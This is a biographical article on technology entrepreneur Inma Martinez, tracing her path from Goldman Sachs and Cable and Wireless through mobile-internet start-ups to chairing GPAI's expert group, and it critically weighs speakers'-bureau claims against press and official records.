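# Inma Martinez: a career from mobile internet start-ups to AI governance

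## Education and early career in banking, telecoms and the mobile internet

Inma Martinez is a Spanish technology entrepreneur and adviser. She moved from banking into telecoms in 1998, started companies in the early years of the mobile internet, and in late 2022 became chair of the Multistakeholder Expert Group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). GPAI is an intergovernmental body set up in 2020 for cooperation on AI. The expert group's members come from research, industry, civil society, trade unions and government, and work in four groups.

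Most accounts of her early career are biographies that speakers' bureaus publish to promote the people they represent, and these rarely cite sources. Many share the same sentences, which also appear on official pages. GPAI's *Inma Martinez* is good evidence for the post she held there, but its sentence on her start-up years is almost identical to one in *Inma Martinez*, a profile published by the bureau Speakers Corner. Biographies that make the same claim may therefore all rely on a single source. Press reports and company releases from the time are better evidence, though they cover products and technologies rather than her. Two interviews add her own recollections.

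### From literature to Goldman Sachs

Martinez came to technology from the humanities. According to *Inma Martinez Profile*, a biography on the agency site Speaking.com, she was a scholar on the US government's Fulbright academic exchange programme in 1988 and holds a doctorate in American literature from the University of Valencia. The profile doesn't give the doctorate's year or thesis title. She also told DataIQ, a London publisher for the data industry, in an interview that she studied literature from her first degree to her PhD.

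Martinez explained that banks in the 1990s hired from many disciplines because they gave recruits long training anyway. She joined Goldman Sachs as an equities analyst, found she had a feel for patterns in numbers, and built a forecasting model in Excel for the volatile Brazilian market. The head of her division singled it out for praise.

Speaker bureaus place her elsewhere in the bank. London Speaker Bureau's Indonesian-language biography, *Inma Martinez*, puts her in private wealth management, and European Speakers' *Inma Martinez* puts her in private banking. Champions Speakers dates her job at Goldman to 1992, then lists Kleinwort in 1995 and Euromoney, a financial publisher, in 1996. London Speaker Bureau agrees that she was a stockbroker at Kleinwort but lists her next employer as the Institute for Infrastructure Finance, while European Speakers mentions Institutional Investor. Euromoney,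 the Institute for Infrastructure Finance and Institutional Investor may be different names for the same job.

The bigger disagreement is over how important she was. *Inma Martinez Profile* gives her "executive positions" at Goldman Sachs and Cable and Wireless, and International Women's Day's *Book IWD Speaker* goes further, claiming that her time at Goldman "revolutionised investment banking". Her own account, of a literature graduate who turned out to be good at quantitative work, is more modest and much easier to believe.

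### Cable and Wireless, and the arrival of WAP

In 1998 she joined Cable and Wireless, a British telecoms group, where according to Speakers Den's *Inma Martinez* she retrained as an engineer of networks that use the Internet Protocol (IP), the rules by which networks pass data to one another. In Speakers Corner's *Can We Avoid A Bladerunner Society?* (2018), she gives her title as Global Head of IP Services, and she told DataIQ that she had teams in the United States and Hong Kong. London Speaker Bureau places her on the strategy team of the Global Markets division under Dick Brown, a newly appointed American chief executive, and says she ran IP services from Hong Kong to Barbados. European Speakers also places her in Global Markets, but as head of research into new technologies, and Thinking Heads calls her a "global director". The accounts agree on the field and mostly on the division,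 but differ on her job. Her first start-up dates from 1999 or 2000, so she had only two years or so for both the retraining and the global role.

Martinez told DataIQ that while at Cable and Wireless she read a report on the internet in Europe by the analyst Mary Meeker. She noticed a paragraph about the Wireless Application Protocol (WAP), which Motorola, Nokia and Ericsson were jointly developing to let mobile phones transmit data. She remembered the paragraph as promising 56 kilobytes per second, "the speed of a fax machine", but she probably misremembered, because WAP did not set a speed. It carried simple pages over whatever connection the network offered. In 1999 that was usually a data call at 9.6 kilobits per second, about a sixth of the nominal rate of a home modem.

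A WAP phone requested web pages through a gateway, a computer that the mobile operator usually ran. Publishers wrote the pages in a stripped-down markup language for small screens. The gateway fetched the requested page, converted it into a compact form and sent it to the phone, which displayed a few lines of text and links.

This was technically sensible but miserable to use. Buchanan, Farrant and colleagues complained in *Improving Mobile Internet Usability* (2001) that many mobile internet systems were difficult to use and inflexible. An article in ERCIM News, the magazine of a European research consortium, identified the time people spent navigating as the core problem of WAP portals, the menu pages from which operators' customers started. If a portal lists twenty links and the screen shows four, someone who wants the seventeenth must scroll past sixteen others on every visit. If that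 link leads to another menu, they must start again, while paying for the call by the minute. Software that notices this person choosing the seventeenth link every morning can move it to the top and remove most of that work. Choosing what each user sees from data about their behaviour is called personalisation. It might save a second or two on a desktop computer, but on a WAP phone it could determine whether users came back at all.

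Several biographies place Martinez at the creation of WAP. Speakers Den and Thoughtworks' *Inma Martinez* both say she was part of its "core development", and an event biography from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, says she belonged to the original development teams. Her own account is hard to reconcile with the strongest of these claims. Three manufacturers were already building the protocol when she read about it in an analyst's report. She told DataIQ that she went on to "embrace the original working groups" for WAP and for XML, a general format for structured data. An employee of a telecoms company could easily have sat on such a group, which would be a real contribution but not the same as designing the standard. None of the biographies names a working group or a document she helped to write.

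### Escape Velocity and Sesami

Martinez left Cable and Wireless to found Escape Velocity. *Inma Martinez Profile* dates this to 2000, and Champions Speakers to 1999. The company sold personalisation software to mobile operators and handset makers. Its engine was called "Sesami", and the profile claims it was the first mobile personalisation system to work in real time.

She gave her fullest description of the engine, which would now be called a recommender system, to Speakers Corner in 2018. Companies selling mobile internet services in 1999 were telling customers that they could load an entire website, such as Yahoo, onto a phone with a tiny black-and-white screen. Her team expected people to hate this. Their software tracked what each person opened and when, and used this to try to predict what they would want at a particular time, such as ten o'clock on a Tuesday morning. She recalled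 that people wanted to read nonsense on Mondays, so the software moved it up the list. The links changed order automatically, without users entering any preferences.

She also said that this type of AI "is known today as a neural network". This is weak evidence of how Sesami worked, because researchers had already been using that term for decades by 1999, and reordering links doesn't require a neural network. A program could behave much as she describes by counting how often each user opens each link in each part of the week, then sorting the menu by that count. Her description would also fit a far more sophisticated system, which Sesami may have been.

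Speakers Academy and JLA's *Inma Martinez* both say that she worked with teams at Cambridge University and Trinity College Dublin to build the system, but neither names a department, researcher or paper. London Speaker Bureau's German biography, *Inmaculada Martinez-Rubio*, says the system personalised the WAP portals of the most important European mobile operators and media companies, but names none of them. *Inma Martinez Profile* adds that the investment bank Lehman Brothers described Escape Velocity as one of Europe's top 20 companies to follow, but gives no report or date. All of this could be true, but an operator's press release or filed accounts would be stronger evidence than more biographies.

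The claim to have been first varies with the teller. "I built the first AI system of the mobile industry globally," Martinez told DataIQ. In the German biography she belonged to the team that developed *one of* the first such systems. The second version is the safer one, since plenty of people were working on the same problem:

- Anderson, Domingos and Weld (2001), in *personalizing websites for mobile*, presented PROTEUS, a program that watched how visitors behaved and adapted a website automatically for each mobile visitor. They tested it on academic and commercial sites.
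- Buchanan and colleagues reported on a personalised WAP news service that AdaptiveInfo, an American company, was developing.
- In Finland, Kolari, Laakko and colleagues (2002), in *Net in Pocket?*, described software that converted web pages for mobile devices. During 2000 and 2001, 81 people used it in their everyday lives, and the researchers drew on their experience to study personalisation, among other things.
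- A company called ChangingWorlds sold ClixSmart Navigator, which learned users' preferences and rearranged an operator's portal to suit them. By the account in ERCIM News, leading European operators had deployed it and it could halve the time needed to reach content.

Escape Velocity may still have been first, since a start-up with working software in 1999 or 2000 could well have been ahead of papers published in 2001 and 2002. But the biographies include no launch date or named customer for Sesami, so there is no way to tell whether it came before the other projects. Those projects do show that the problem was real and that automatic personalisation was a serious answer to it, so the core of Martinez's story is plausible.

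### Visual Radio

Her second start-up raises harder questions because the biographies can be compared with records. *Inma Martinez Profile* says she founded Visual Radio in Finland and later sold it to Nokia, and that all of Nokia's multimedia handsets came to contain the software. London Speaker Bureau's Indonesian biography places the company in Oulu, describes it as a pioneer of mobile music and video streaming, and dates Nokia's purchase to 2007. The bureau's German biography gives the same year and names the company as Visual Radio Oy ("Oy" marks a Finnish limited company). Thinking Heads says Nokia acquired both Visual Radio and Escape Velocity. The more detailed biographies report no such sale of Escape Velocity, so Thinking Heads appears to have merged two stories.

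Nokia had a product called Visual Radio. The trade-press report *Nokia, HP 'Visualize' Mobile Radio* states that Nokia introduced the concept in October 2003 and covers an agreement for Hewlett-Packard (HP) to sell and host it. *Visual Radio* (Vesterbacka and Wasenius, 2004), a presentation that an HP manager and a Nokia manager gave in Monaco in November 2004, used the slogan "Created by Nokia – Powered by HP". In March 2005 the Finnish station Kiss FM became the first in the world to broadcast with Visual Radio. The announcement, GlobeNewswire's *Kiss FM begins Visual Radio broadcasts*, describes it as a "unique new concept developed by Nokia".

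The product combined the station's ordinary FM broadcast, received through a tuner in the phone, with text and pictures sent over GPRS, the packet-data service then used by mobile networks. The text and pictures matched what was on air and included the song and artist, album details and tour dates. Listeners could also answer a poll, enter a competition, or buy a ring tone or concert ticket. At the station, software connected to the existing automation system prepared this material, and a server that HP ran sent it to the phones. Kiss FM listeners paid no subscription, only their operator's normal price for data. Much of the product's commercial appeal was to operators, who badly wanted their customers to start using GPRS.

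According to Vesterbacka and Wasenius, Nokia provided the overall specification, the handset application, the station's tool and the server software, while HP handled sales, integration, operation and support. By March 2005 Nokia had a general manager for its Visual Radio business.

Nokia had the concept, the name and the software years before 2007, so it cannot have acquired them through a purchase that year. Its product also doesn't fit the description of a streaming company, because the sound arrived by FM and the data link carried the text and graphics. Either Martinez's company made something different under the same name, or the biographies describe it loosely.

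The slides and the announcement don't rule out a small supplier, because they are marketing and Nokia had no particular reason to credit one in them. A Finnish firm could have written part of the software under contract, or built services on top of it, and Nokia could have later bought that firm or hired its people. The career dates on Champions Speakers suggest something like this. The site lists Martinez as chief executive of "Jutel Visual Radio" in 2004, after Nokia had introduced the concept, and places her at NEBU, a Nokia innovation unit, in 2007. The company's name suggests a venture tied to another company, Jutel, more than a start-up she founded alone. An entry in the Finnish company register, or a Nokia announcement of the purchase, would settle the question. For now it is reasonable to believe that she ran a business called Visual Radio and then worked for Nokia. The claim that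 she founded the company behind Nokia's Visual Radio and sold it to Nokia is much stronger, and the records from 2003 to 2005 are evidence against it.

### Praise from the press

Nearly every biography of Martinez quotes praise from the business press, but the wording varies. In the most common version, Fortune and Time both describe her as one of Europe's top talents in "social engagement through technology". INCIBE instead gives her field as digital human behaviour. *Inma Martinez Profile* adds human factors to social engagement in one paragraph, and in another has Time, Fortune and Fast Company calling her one of the world's top digital media strategists. Time and Fortune shared a publisher, so they could have used the same phrase, but a real quotation would have one wording, and no biography gives an issue, a date or a journalist's name. The praise is best treated as the bureaus' own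 until the original article is found.

Fast Company's "firestarter" label is better sourced. London Speaker Bureau, in an English-language biography, attributes it to the "Fast Talk Forum, Nov 2000". Fast Talk was the magazine's series of live discussions, and Holmes (2001), in the public-relations trade press, records one in London that month. The label may well come from the event rather than an article, which would make it more an organiser's introduction than a journalist's verdict.

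According to Cominsights, Red Herring, a technology business magazine, ranked Martinez 25th among the top 40 women in technology in 2005. Cominsights also gives the nickname "free radical". Such specific details are a little risky to invent because they are easy to check against the original list, but so far they too rest only on the biographies.

The last of Martinez's early honours came from a vote at the European Leadership Forum, a BusinessWeek conference for chief executives and government officials. *Inma Martinez Profile* dates the vote to 2001 and reports that it named her the best contributor to the formation of "digital media strategy". JLA describes her contribution as being to "strategy" only, in a session on Europe's digital economy. According to London Speaker Bureau, the conference started her work as an adviser to the European Union.

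## Advising companies and governments, and writing on technology

By 2002 Martinez was advising other companies as well as starting her own, and she did both for years. According to Speakers Den, she led start-ups from 1999 and advised multinationals "in the interim periods". It lists Nokia, LG, Palm, HP and the Finnish phone maker Benefon among her clients.

### Consultancy and investment

Her first advisory firm was Sense Worldwide, which helped companies anticipate what customers would want and develop products to match. *Inma Martinez Profile* states that she was a director there from 2002 to 2004 and advised the BBC, Channel 4, Nokia, HP, Unilever and SC Johnson on innovation, branding and product development. Reinmoeller and Giudici's *Sense Worldwide*, a case study for Cranfield School of Management, also documents the firm, but this account of her role relies on the profile alone.

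In 2006 Martinez founded Stradbroke Advisors, which advised technology, media and internet companies on strategy and helped them raise money. Power to the Pixel's *Inma Martinez*, a biography written for a film and digital media audience, lists Nokia, Apple, Universal, HP and the BBC as corporate clients, along with the venture capital firms 3i and Index Ventures. The venture capital firms may have paid for advice, or she may have brought them companies to invest in. No biography names a company for which Stradbroke raised money, so it is hard to judge how much of its business was fundraising. From 2005 she also worked with film and television producers in Britain and Australia looking for new sources of revenue and more direct contact with their audiences.

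She became a partner at Opus Corporate Finance in London in 2010. The firm advised mid-sized British and European businesses. Corporate finance advisers generally help such clients buy or sell companies and find investors. This was the closest she had come to her old career in banking. *Inma Martinez Profile* says she was a "long-time partner" but gives no leaving date. It also lists an advisory position at Blyk, a mobile operator that ran its service over another company's network.

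Her later business work moved towards data. According to Cominsights, Right Brain Future, an agency she founded, developed products from data, and she led AI and data projects for private clients. The subjects included online security in education, smart cities and precision livestock farming, which uses sensors and software to monitor animals.

Cominsights also lists her as a venture partner at Deep Science Ventures. Dominic Falcao, one of its founding directors, created the firm in 2016, according to Lux Capital's *The Orthogonal Bet*, so her role dates from that year or later. The firm picks a problem and builds a company to tackle it, either in-house or with partners. Several biographies call it an accelerator, though that term usually means a programme for existing start-ups. Innovate UK KTN's *Deep Science Ventures* gives its four main sectors as climate, pharmaceuticals, agriculture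 and computation. The firm invests alongside others when a company is being formed, and invests again at the next stage in 20 to 30% of its companies.

An author note at HuffPost gave her full title as "Venture Partner, Data Sciences and Product Innovation". Venture partners usually advise a fund and its companies part-time rather than run the fund. Speakers Corner still gave her this title in November 2023, but The Org, a website that compiles career profiles, now lists it among her past roles. No biography names a company she helped to build there.

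### British public roles

Speakers Corner credits Martinez with "prestigious government appointments" in Britain and Spain. The British roles are a mixed lot.

According to London Speaker Bureau Asia, she sat on the investment board of an innovation fund at the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (which it misnames the "Department of Sport, Media and Culture") in 2009 and 2010. Speakers Den places the fund at Sport England, which seems more likely because that public body distributes money for grassroots sport. The seat would have given her some say over public money, but the biographies don't mention anything the board funded.

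Her role at UK Trade and Investment (UKTI), the government's export and investment agency, was closer to an ambassador's. UKTI's Catalyst programme recruited business leaders to promote Britain as a commercial partner. Speakers Den says the agency "invited" her in 2010 to be a spokesperson on the digital economy, entrepreneurship and knowledge transfer, and lists talks she gave for it in Zagreb, Madrid and Shanghai. Other biographies say she was appointed. GPAI describes her in the present tense as "an appointed advisor" to UKTI in a profile written after she became chair of its expert group in late 2022, although the government had replaced the agency with a new trade department in 2016.

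*Inma Martinez Profile* lists her as chair of the Digital Media Panel, "a government advisory think-tank at the ITC". The ITC appears to be the City of London's Information Technology Company, a livery company (a modern version of a trade guild) that made her a fellow in 2005, a freeman in 2007 and a liveryman in 2008. Her role was probably less governmental than the profile's description suggests, because the company's panels can advise ministers but it isn't part of the government.

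The accounts also differ over the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. London Speaker Bureau Asia calls her a "founding member", Speakers Corner calls her an adviser to its board, and Speakers Academy says only that she "collaborates with" it. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG* dates the group's first registration to March 2017 and says that such groups are formed by MPs and members of the House of Lords and have no official status in Parliament. Martinez was neither an MP nor a peer, so she can't have been a founding member in the usual sense. She could have sat on the advisory board, which takes outsiders. The University of Sheffield's *Sheffield Experts to Shape National AI Policy through APPG Advisory Board*, for example, describes a professor joining it to represent the university. None of the biographies says which organisation Martinez represented, or when.

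### The European Commission and the United Nations

By most accounts, her European advisory work began in 2001. Thoughtworks calls her an independent adviser to the "EU Technology Commission". No EU institution has that name, and Thoughtworks presumably means the European Commission, the EU's executive, or one of its departments. Gordon Poole, another speakers' bureau, refers to "expert testimonies across various technology boards". GPAI's profile describes a more formal role, as an "appointed advisor" to Commission working groups.

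A member of a Commission expert group has a continuing mandate, whereas a witness may attend only one meeting. The word "testimonies" suggests that Martinez gave evidence occasionally. According to Thoughtworks, she took part as a Big Data expert in a summit for chief information officers during the Dutch presidency of the EU Council in 2016. This is the only event that is easy to date, and it was a conference appearance. An entry in the Commission's register of expert groups would be good evidence of a more formal role.

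Some biographies also give her a part in making policy. According to Speakers Corner, she gave evidence at the Commission on AI and the misuse of citizens' data "in light of new GDPR policies". The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, in 2016 and began to apply it in 2018. The wording suggests that she discussed the consequences of existing rules. Grupo BCC, a Spanish bureau, goes further and says her testimony and sector strategies contributed to "numerous strategies and policies" for the single market, but it doesn't name any. The biographies support the idea that she spoke to officials about data and AI, but they give no reason to credit her with any of the text of the GDPR or the later AI Act.

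Leading Minds describes similar work for other international bodies. She spoke at the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) about how the "fourth industrial revolution", the spread of AI and connected machines through industry, would affect developing countries. She also collaborated with UNESCO on an initiative to bring more cultures into the development of AI, and with the European Space Agency on human and robotic exploration. The bureau gives no dates or job titles, and "collaborator" could mean anything from a single workshop to years of work. Her work with the space agency is the most substantial, since it led to a book.

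### Sarawak

Martinez advised the Sarawak Centre of Performance Excellence (Scope) in Malaysia from 2019, according to London Speaker Bureau Asia. Gordon Poole says the work concerned digital transformation strategies for civil society and government-owned businesses. Speakers Corner misleadingly attributes the centre to "the Malaysian government". The Star's *Improving standards* (2017) reports that Scope is a private entity that runs development programmes for companies and is wholly owned by Yayasan Sarawak, a foundation in the state of Sarawak. Scope has close ties to the state government, whose chief minister opened it in August 2017, but advising Scope does not amount to advising the national government.

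Some outside evidence supports the connection. Asia School of Business, which was working with Scope on training for the state, listed Martinez among the speakers at a Digital Leadership Forum. It introduced her as an expert member of GPAI, so the event took place in 2021 or later. Her appearance shows that she had contact with one of Scope's partners, but she could have spoken there without being an adviser. AI Speakers Agency now calls her a former adviser.

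### Spain's advisory council on AI

Her place on Spain's Artificial Intelligence Advisory Council is the best documented of these posts. The economy minister, Nadia Calviño, created the council in July 2020 through an order in the official gazette, *Orden ETD/670/2020* (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2020). Its job was to advise the ministry on AI policy, propose changes to the national AI strategy and help assess the effects of AI on industry, public administration and society. The minister chaired it and appointed between 10 and 20 experts for renewable two-year terms. They were unpaid and could not have contracts with the ministry. The full council had to meet at least twice a year, and its reports were not binding.

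CIT UPC's *Researcher Carme Torras, member of the new artificial intelligence advisory council* (2020) puts the original membership at 18 experts. London Speaker Bureau Asia dates Martinez's appointment to that same July. The order names no members, but *Presentation of the Objectives and Measures of the National Strategy* (2020), a notice from the DaSCI Institute, a data science centre in Andalusia, for a webinar on 18 December, describes her as a council member, misspelling her first name as "Imna". The notice is good confirmation because a false claim would have been awkward in front of another speaker, Laura Flores, the ministry's deputy director general for AI, whose office appears to have run the council's secretariat.

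The council had some influence on policy. Spain published its AI strategy that December, and the acknowledgements in La Moncloa's *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* list the council's working subgroups as the only external contributors. The individual members aren't named, so Martinez's own contribution is unknown.

It is also unclear whether or when she left the council. Her first term would have ended in July 2022. Grupo BCC and Leading Minds list her as a current member in biographies that also call her chair of GPAI's expert group, which suggests that the ministry renewed her term. ESMARTCITY (2023) reported that the council was still working in December 2023, when it helped choose a member of the governing board of Spain's AI supervision agency. A later biography from Thinking Heads describes her Spanish role as a past one, while The Org still lists it as current.

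Martinez probably served on the 2020 council into at least late 2022, but her status after that is uncertain. Other members' dates vary too much to settle it. In CVs that La Moncloa, the prime minister's office, published in April 2026, one expert's membership ran from 2021 to 2023, another's lasted until 2025, and a third's began in 2020 and has no end date. The CVs belong to members of a newer advisory committee at the AI supervision agency. Martinez is not on the list of that committee's members in La Moncloa's *Comité Asesor del Laboratorio de Ideas en IA*, but the committee is separate from the 2020 council, so her absence doesn't show whether she had left the council. The International Advisory Council on AI that Boletín Oficial del Estado (2024) announced is also a separate body.

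### Two books about industries in transition

Martinez published *The Fifth Industrial Revolution* in November 2019 with Deusto, an imprint of the Spanish publisher Planeta. Grupo BCC's promotional summary presents space as new infrastructure for economic growth, which governments first used as a political weapon and private companies are now turning into a competitive market. Martinez asks why entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Richard Branson invest in space transport and telecommunications, and looks at start-ups working on Moon mining, logistics and medicine in space. She also argues, more philosophically, that people are natural explorers and "neotenic" thinkers, meaning they keep a childlike curiosity into adulthood.

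The data in the argument comes from satellites that observe the Earth. A company can sell services based on this data without building a rocket. This is probably the most practical part of the thesis, since it gives businesses on the ground a reason to care about space. AI has no role in the summary.

*The Future of the Automotive Industry*, Martinez's book published in June 2021 by Apress, part of Springer Nature, mainly argues that carmaking will become a service industry. Cars first used software for internal diagnostics, then connected to other devices over Bluetooth, and finally joined the internet through 5G. Once a car is a "computer on wheels", it can collect data about its own condition and the people inside it, and companies can build services on that data. The case studies cover AI and data analytics in design, efficiency prediction, safety and simulating how a car will behave.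 As in her account of Sesami, her phone-menu software, the value comes from learning how people behave and adapting the product to them.

### From digital strategist to "AI scientist"

Most of her biographies are undated, but the events they mention give a rough order. Power to the Pixel's biography, which mentions no dated event after the founding of Stradbroke in 2006, calls her a "digital media strategist". Speakers Den's, written in 2010 or later, calls her a "Product Maverick" and doesn't mention AI. Two biographies written after the creation of Deep Science Ventures in 2016 call her a "data scientist" (Cominsights) and a "Behavioural Learning (BL) Data Scientist" (HuffPost). INCIBE's biography, written soon after the 2019 book, calls her an "artificial intelligence and digital scientist", the first datable use of the AI label. Speakers Corner was using "A.I. Scientist" by November 2023.

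Her new title is based largely on old work. INCIBE cites her personalisation of the early mobile internet, along with WAP, streaming, wearable technology and the connected car. Speakers Academy also cites her mobile recommendation system. Recommender systems are a form of AI, so the relabelling is defensible, but it came about twenty years after the product. Her projects at Right Brain Future are more recent evidence for the title, as are two lists from 2018. The trade publication Enterprise Management 360 put her first in a list of ten women changing the data field, and the research firm Cognilytica included her among 50 AI influencers to follow on Twitter.

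None of this work is scientific research in the usual sense. The biographies cite no AI papers or research posts, and her doctorate is in literature. "Technology entrepreneur and adviser" fits the evidence much better than "scientist".

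## At the Global Partnership on AI: expert, then chair

Martinez joined GPAI in 2021, and by the end of 2022 her fellow experts had elected her chair. This part of her career is much easier to check than her start-up years, because GPAI published its rules, annual reports and ministers' declarations.

### How GPAI worked

A council of all the member governments had the final say under GPAI's *Terms of Reference*, which its members approved in Tokyo on 22 November 2022. Ministers met once a year to admit new members and approve themes for the experts' work. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved projects and budgets. One country led the council each year, supported by the previous leader and the next one. Japan led in 2023, after France and before India.

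Each government could nominate up to three experts, and other people could put themselves forward. The Executive Council appointed the experts for three years. They served unpaid and as individuals, so an expert nominated by Spain did not speak for Spain. All of them belonged to the Multistakeholder Expert Group, and most of the work happened in its four working groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Support centres in Montreal and Paris organised meetings and helped run projects, and Japan later added one in Tokyo. The OECD hosted a secretariat that served the governments.

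Governments and experts each held six seats on a steering committee, which turned the working groups' proposals into an annual work plan and sent it to the Executive Council for approval. A decision needed a two-thirds majority if any member objected. With all twelve members voting, that meant eight votes, so neither governments nor experts could pass a contested decision alone.

The experts elected their chair every year by majority vote and could re-elect the same person twice. Experts from government could not stand. The chair led the steering committee jointly with the country leading the council, and helped edit the annual report. This gave the chair regular access to governments but little authority over them. She could propose a project and argue for it, but the Executive Council decided whether it went ahead, and GPAI membership placed no legal obligations on countries.

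Her biographies make the group sound more scientific and more powerful than it was. One from the bureau Premium Speakers describes it as "150+ AI scientists developing AI policy". The total is about right, but GPAI's *Multistakeholder Expert Group Annual Report* (2023) lists only 56% of the 150 experts, or about 84 people, as coming from science. Another 21% came from industry, 8% from civil society, 7% from international organisations, 6% from government and 2% from trade unions. The exact number of AI scientists is unclear, because some of the industry members were certainly AI scientists, while the membership list also includes law professors and a sociologist. GPAI's terms of reference also directed it to focus on applying AI in practice "rather than on developing high-level AI norms or policy".

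### AI for farmers

Martinez told the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto that the Spanish government nominated her in 2021, according to rough captions published by the IGF (2023). She already sat on Spain's AI advisory council, which may explain the choice. Gordon Poole says she was appointed to the innovation and commercialisation group in March 2021.

By 2022 that group had three projects, on agriculture, AI in small businesses, and intellectual property. GPAI (2022) names Martinez and Daniela Rus, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as leaders of the agriculture project, which grew out of the small-business one and started in February 2022. Martinez told the Kyoto audience that the project began when she joined the group, and the captions, though garbled, suggest that it was her idea.

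The aim was to persuade independent farmers and co-operatives that AI could pay for itself. In *Broad Adoption of AI by SMEs in the Agriculture and Farming Sector*, Martínez and Rus (2022) described their plan to collect examples of AI that farms had used in the previous five years, sort them into consistent categories and publish them on a searchable website. Specialists from the United States, Canada and Japan helped gather the cases through questionnaires. Universidad Loyola in Andalusia, where Martinez was directing a master's programme in AI by late 2023, turned the cases into a database.

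One example concerns tropical fruit shipped to Europe. Growers in South and Central America lose their income if a supermarket rejects a cargo on arrival, sometimes without giving a reason. Hispatec, a Spanish company, predicts when the fruit will ripen and monitors it with sensors on the way. The grower can then show that the fruit arrived in the agreed condition, which makes it harder for the buyer to back out. This is a good use of prediction, though the data only helps growers if it counts as evidence under their contract and they can afford to enforce that contract against a supermarket.

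Another company, TUPL, used European satellite data to warn farmers about pests and dry soil, sending alerts over WhatsApp where farmers preferred it. Japan's national agricultural research organisation, NARO, contributed a method for calculating the best date to harvest mandarins. NARO also showed how co-operatives share expensive machinery, and Martínez and Rus thought farmers in poorer countries could share robots in the same way.

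They also concluded that AI was not creating unemployment in agriculture, but their evidence can't support so broad a claim. They were collecting examples of AI deployments in order to encourage more of them, and their questionnaires asked about commercial benefits, so respondents were unlikely to mention labourers who had lost work to a machine. The three cases they featured also don't include figures for yields, costs or farmers' incomes, which a farmer deciding whether to buy would want first.

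They planned to launch a first version of the website in December 2023. Universidad Loyola's *GPAI-Broad Adoption of AI by Agricultural & Farming SMEs* records a second phase from June that year, with €25,000 to test the site with experts, farmers and associations. At GPAI's summit in New Delhi that December, Martinez was still describing what the "Agro Portal" would do. According to IndiaAI's *India Presidency puts agriculture on top for AI led transformation* (2023), she hoped to partner with national farming innovation centres, starting with France, Spain and the Netherlands. Her point that better information could raise a farmer's income without raising the yield was a stronger argument for AI than the one about jobs. Grain with too little protein for human consumption is sold as animal feed at a much lower price.

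The project had some political success. In GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), the ministers at New Delhi made sustainable agriculture a new priority for the whole organisation. India, which was about to take over the lead, had pushed for this, so the credit isn't all hers. But she had been working on the subject for almost two years by then, and the agriculture project is more clearly hers than anything else GPAI did in this period.

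### Chair in the year of ChatGPT

Joanna Shields, a member of Britain's House of Lords, had chaired the expert group for two years when she handed over to Martinez at the Tokyo summit in November 2022. In her foreword to GPAI's *Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary Annual Report* for 2022, Shields asked governments to trust the experts more and to act on their research. About a week after the summit, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and much of what GPAI had planned for 2023 suddenly looked out of date.

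The main account of what followed is the expert group's own annual report for 2023. Martinez signed the foreword, and under GPAI's rules an editorial committee that included her led the drafting. The report is a good source on the group's activities but a poor basis for judging their quality.

According to the foreword, the US members of GPAI asked for a quick analysis of how generative AI would add to the existing challenges. In January 2023, Martinez called together the support centres and the heads of the working groups and proposed a "town hall", an open meeting without the usual hierarchy between governments and experts. She borrowed the format from start-ups. She explained that the group could react because its new chair happened to have a direct relationship with one of the member governments.

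The town hall took place on 15 May, four months after she proposed it. That was slow for a quick analysis, though not for an organisation of volunteers answering to more than two dozen governments. Experts gave presentations, and members asked which risks existing laws failed to cover and who should be liable when something went wrong. They also asked about copyright, personal data, how to tell AI-generated content from human work, and how to define generative AI. GPAI summarises these questions at length but records few of the answers. The experts' main recommendation was to give scientists and developers outside the large companies the resources to build AI themselves. The meeting also led to a proposal for a project called SAFE, on the safety and assurance of generative AI, which would be the first to involve all four working groups.

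### Eighteen answers to the G7

Four days after the town hall, the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima. Their communiqué set up the Hiroshima AI Process, a series of ministerial talks on generative AI, in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI. The G7 encouraged the OECD to consider policy analysis and encouraged GPAI "to conduct practical projects". Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes the five topics the leaders suggested: governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use.

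Martinez's foreword describes a bigger role, in which the G7 "convened" GPAI to provide "specific advisory and strategic solutions". The annual report also presents the G7's call as a result of the town hall. The town hall took place four days before the call, but officials usually negotiate such communiqués for weeks, so it is unlikely to have prompted it.

In October she told the forum in Kyoto that GPAI had an answer to every point on the G7's list. The foreword mentions 18 solutions to ten areas of concern. The ten were probably the draft principles for AI developers that the G7's digital ministers (2023) had issued on 7 September, since her remarks in Kyoto echo their wording. Under those principles, developers should, among other things, assess risks before releasing a system, fix vulnerabilities afterwards, label AI-generated content and direct AI towards problems such as climate change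 and health.

This mostly meant matching existing work to a new list. Martinez said the experts already had projects under way in these areas, and the intellectual property project, for example, had started in 2022. The annual report also puts the number of projects the group delivered in 2023 at 18. If they are the same 18, the entire programme counted as a response to the G7. Almost any project would fit the list, because one of its principles was as broad as using AI for the world's greatest challenges.

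Some of the work did respond to generative AI, though. The most concrete proposal was that anyone releasing a new foundation model, the kind of large general model behind ChatGPT, should also provide a reliable way to detect its output. At the forum, Alan Paic, the head of GPAI's secretariat, said some countries had already put this into their legislation. Martinez said experts had presented it to the US Congress and the European Parliament. In her foreword, she writes that governments had incorporated some of GPAI's proposals into "Executive Orders and AI directives", but she doesn't name any. The detection idea was also popular well beyond GPAI, so similar wording in a law wouldn't prove that it came from GPAI.

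### The Montreal workshop and the Academy

In September, 80 people from 18 countries met in Montreal for a two-day "innovation workshop". The Montreal support centre had proposed such an event in earlier years without success, and Martinez wrote that she and the centres had "fought hard for it". Governments and experts worked in mixed teams using the "double diamond", a design method in which a team collects as many problems as it can and picks the most important, then does the same with solutions.

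The organisers had planned three tracks: governing generative AI, limiting its effects, and climate change. Climate was one of the four priorities that the member governments had set for GPAI, but in 2023 people were more interested in generative AI, and the organisers cancelled the climate track because too few signed up.

The two remaining tracks produced 44 proposals, and participants rated the event nine out of ten on average. The 2024 work plan listed five of the proposals as possible future projects. They covered access to computing power, checks on whether AI developers follow safety codes, a shared workspace for GPAI, an educational "Academy" and, despite the cancelled track, climate change. None had secure funding. Canada and France paid for GPAI's basic project budget, but the new projects needed additional money, so each had to wait for a government to adopt it.

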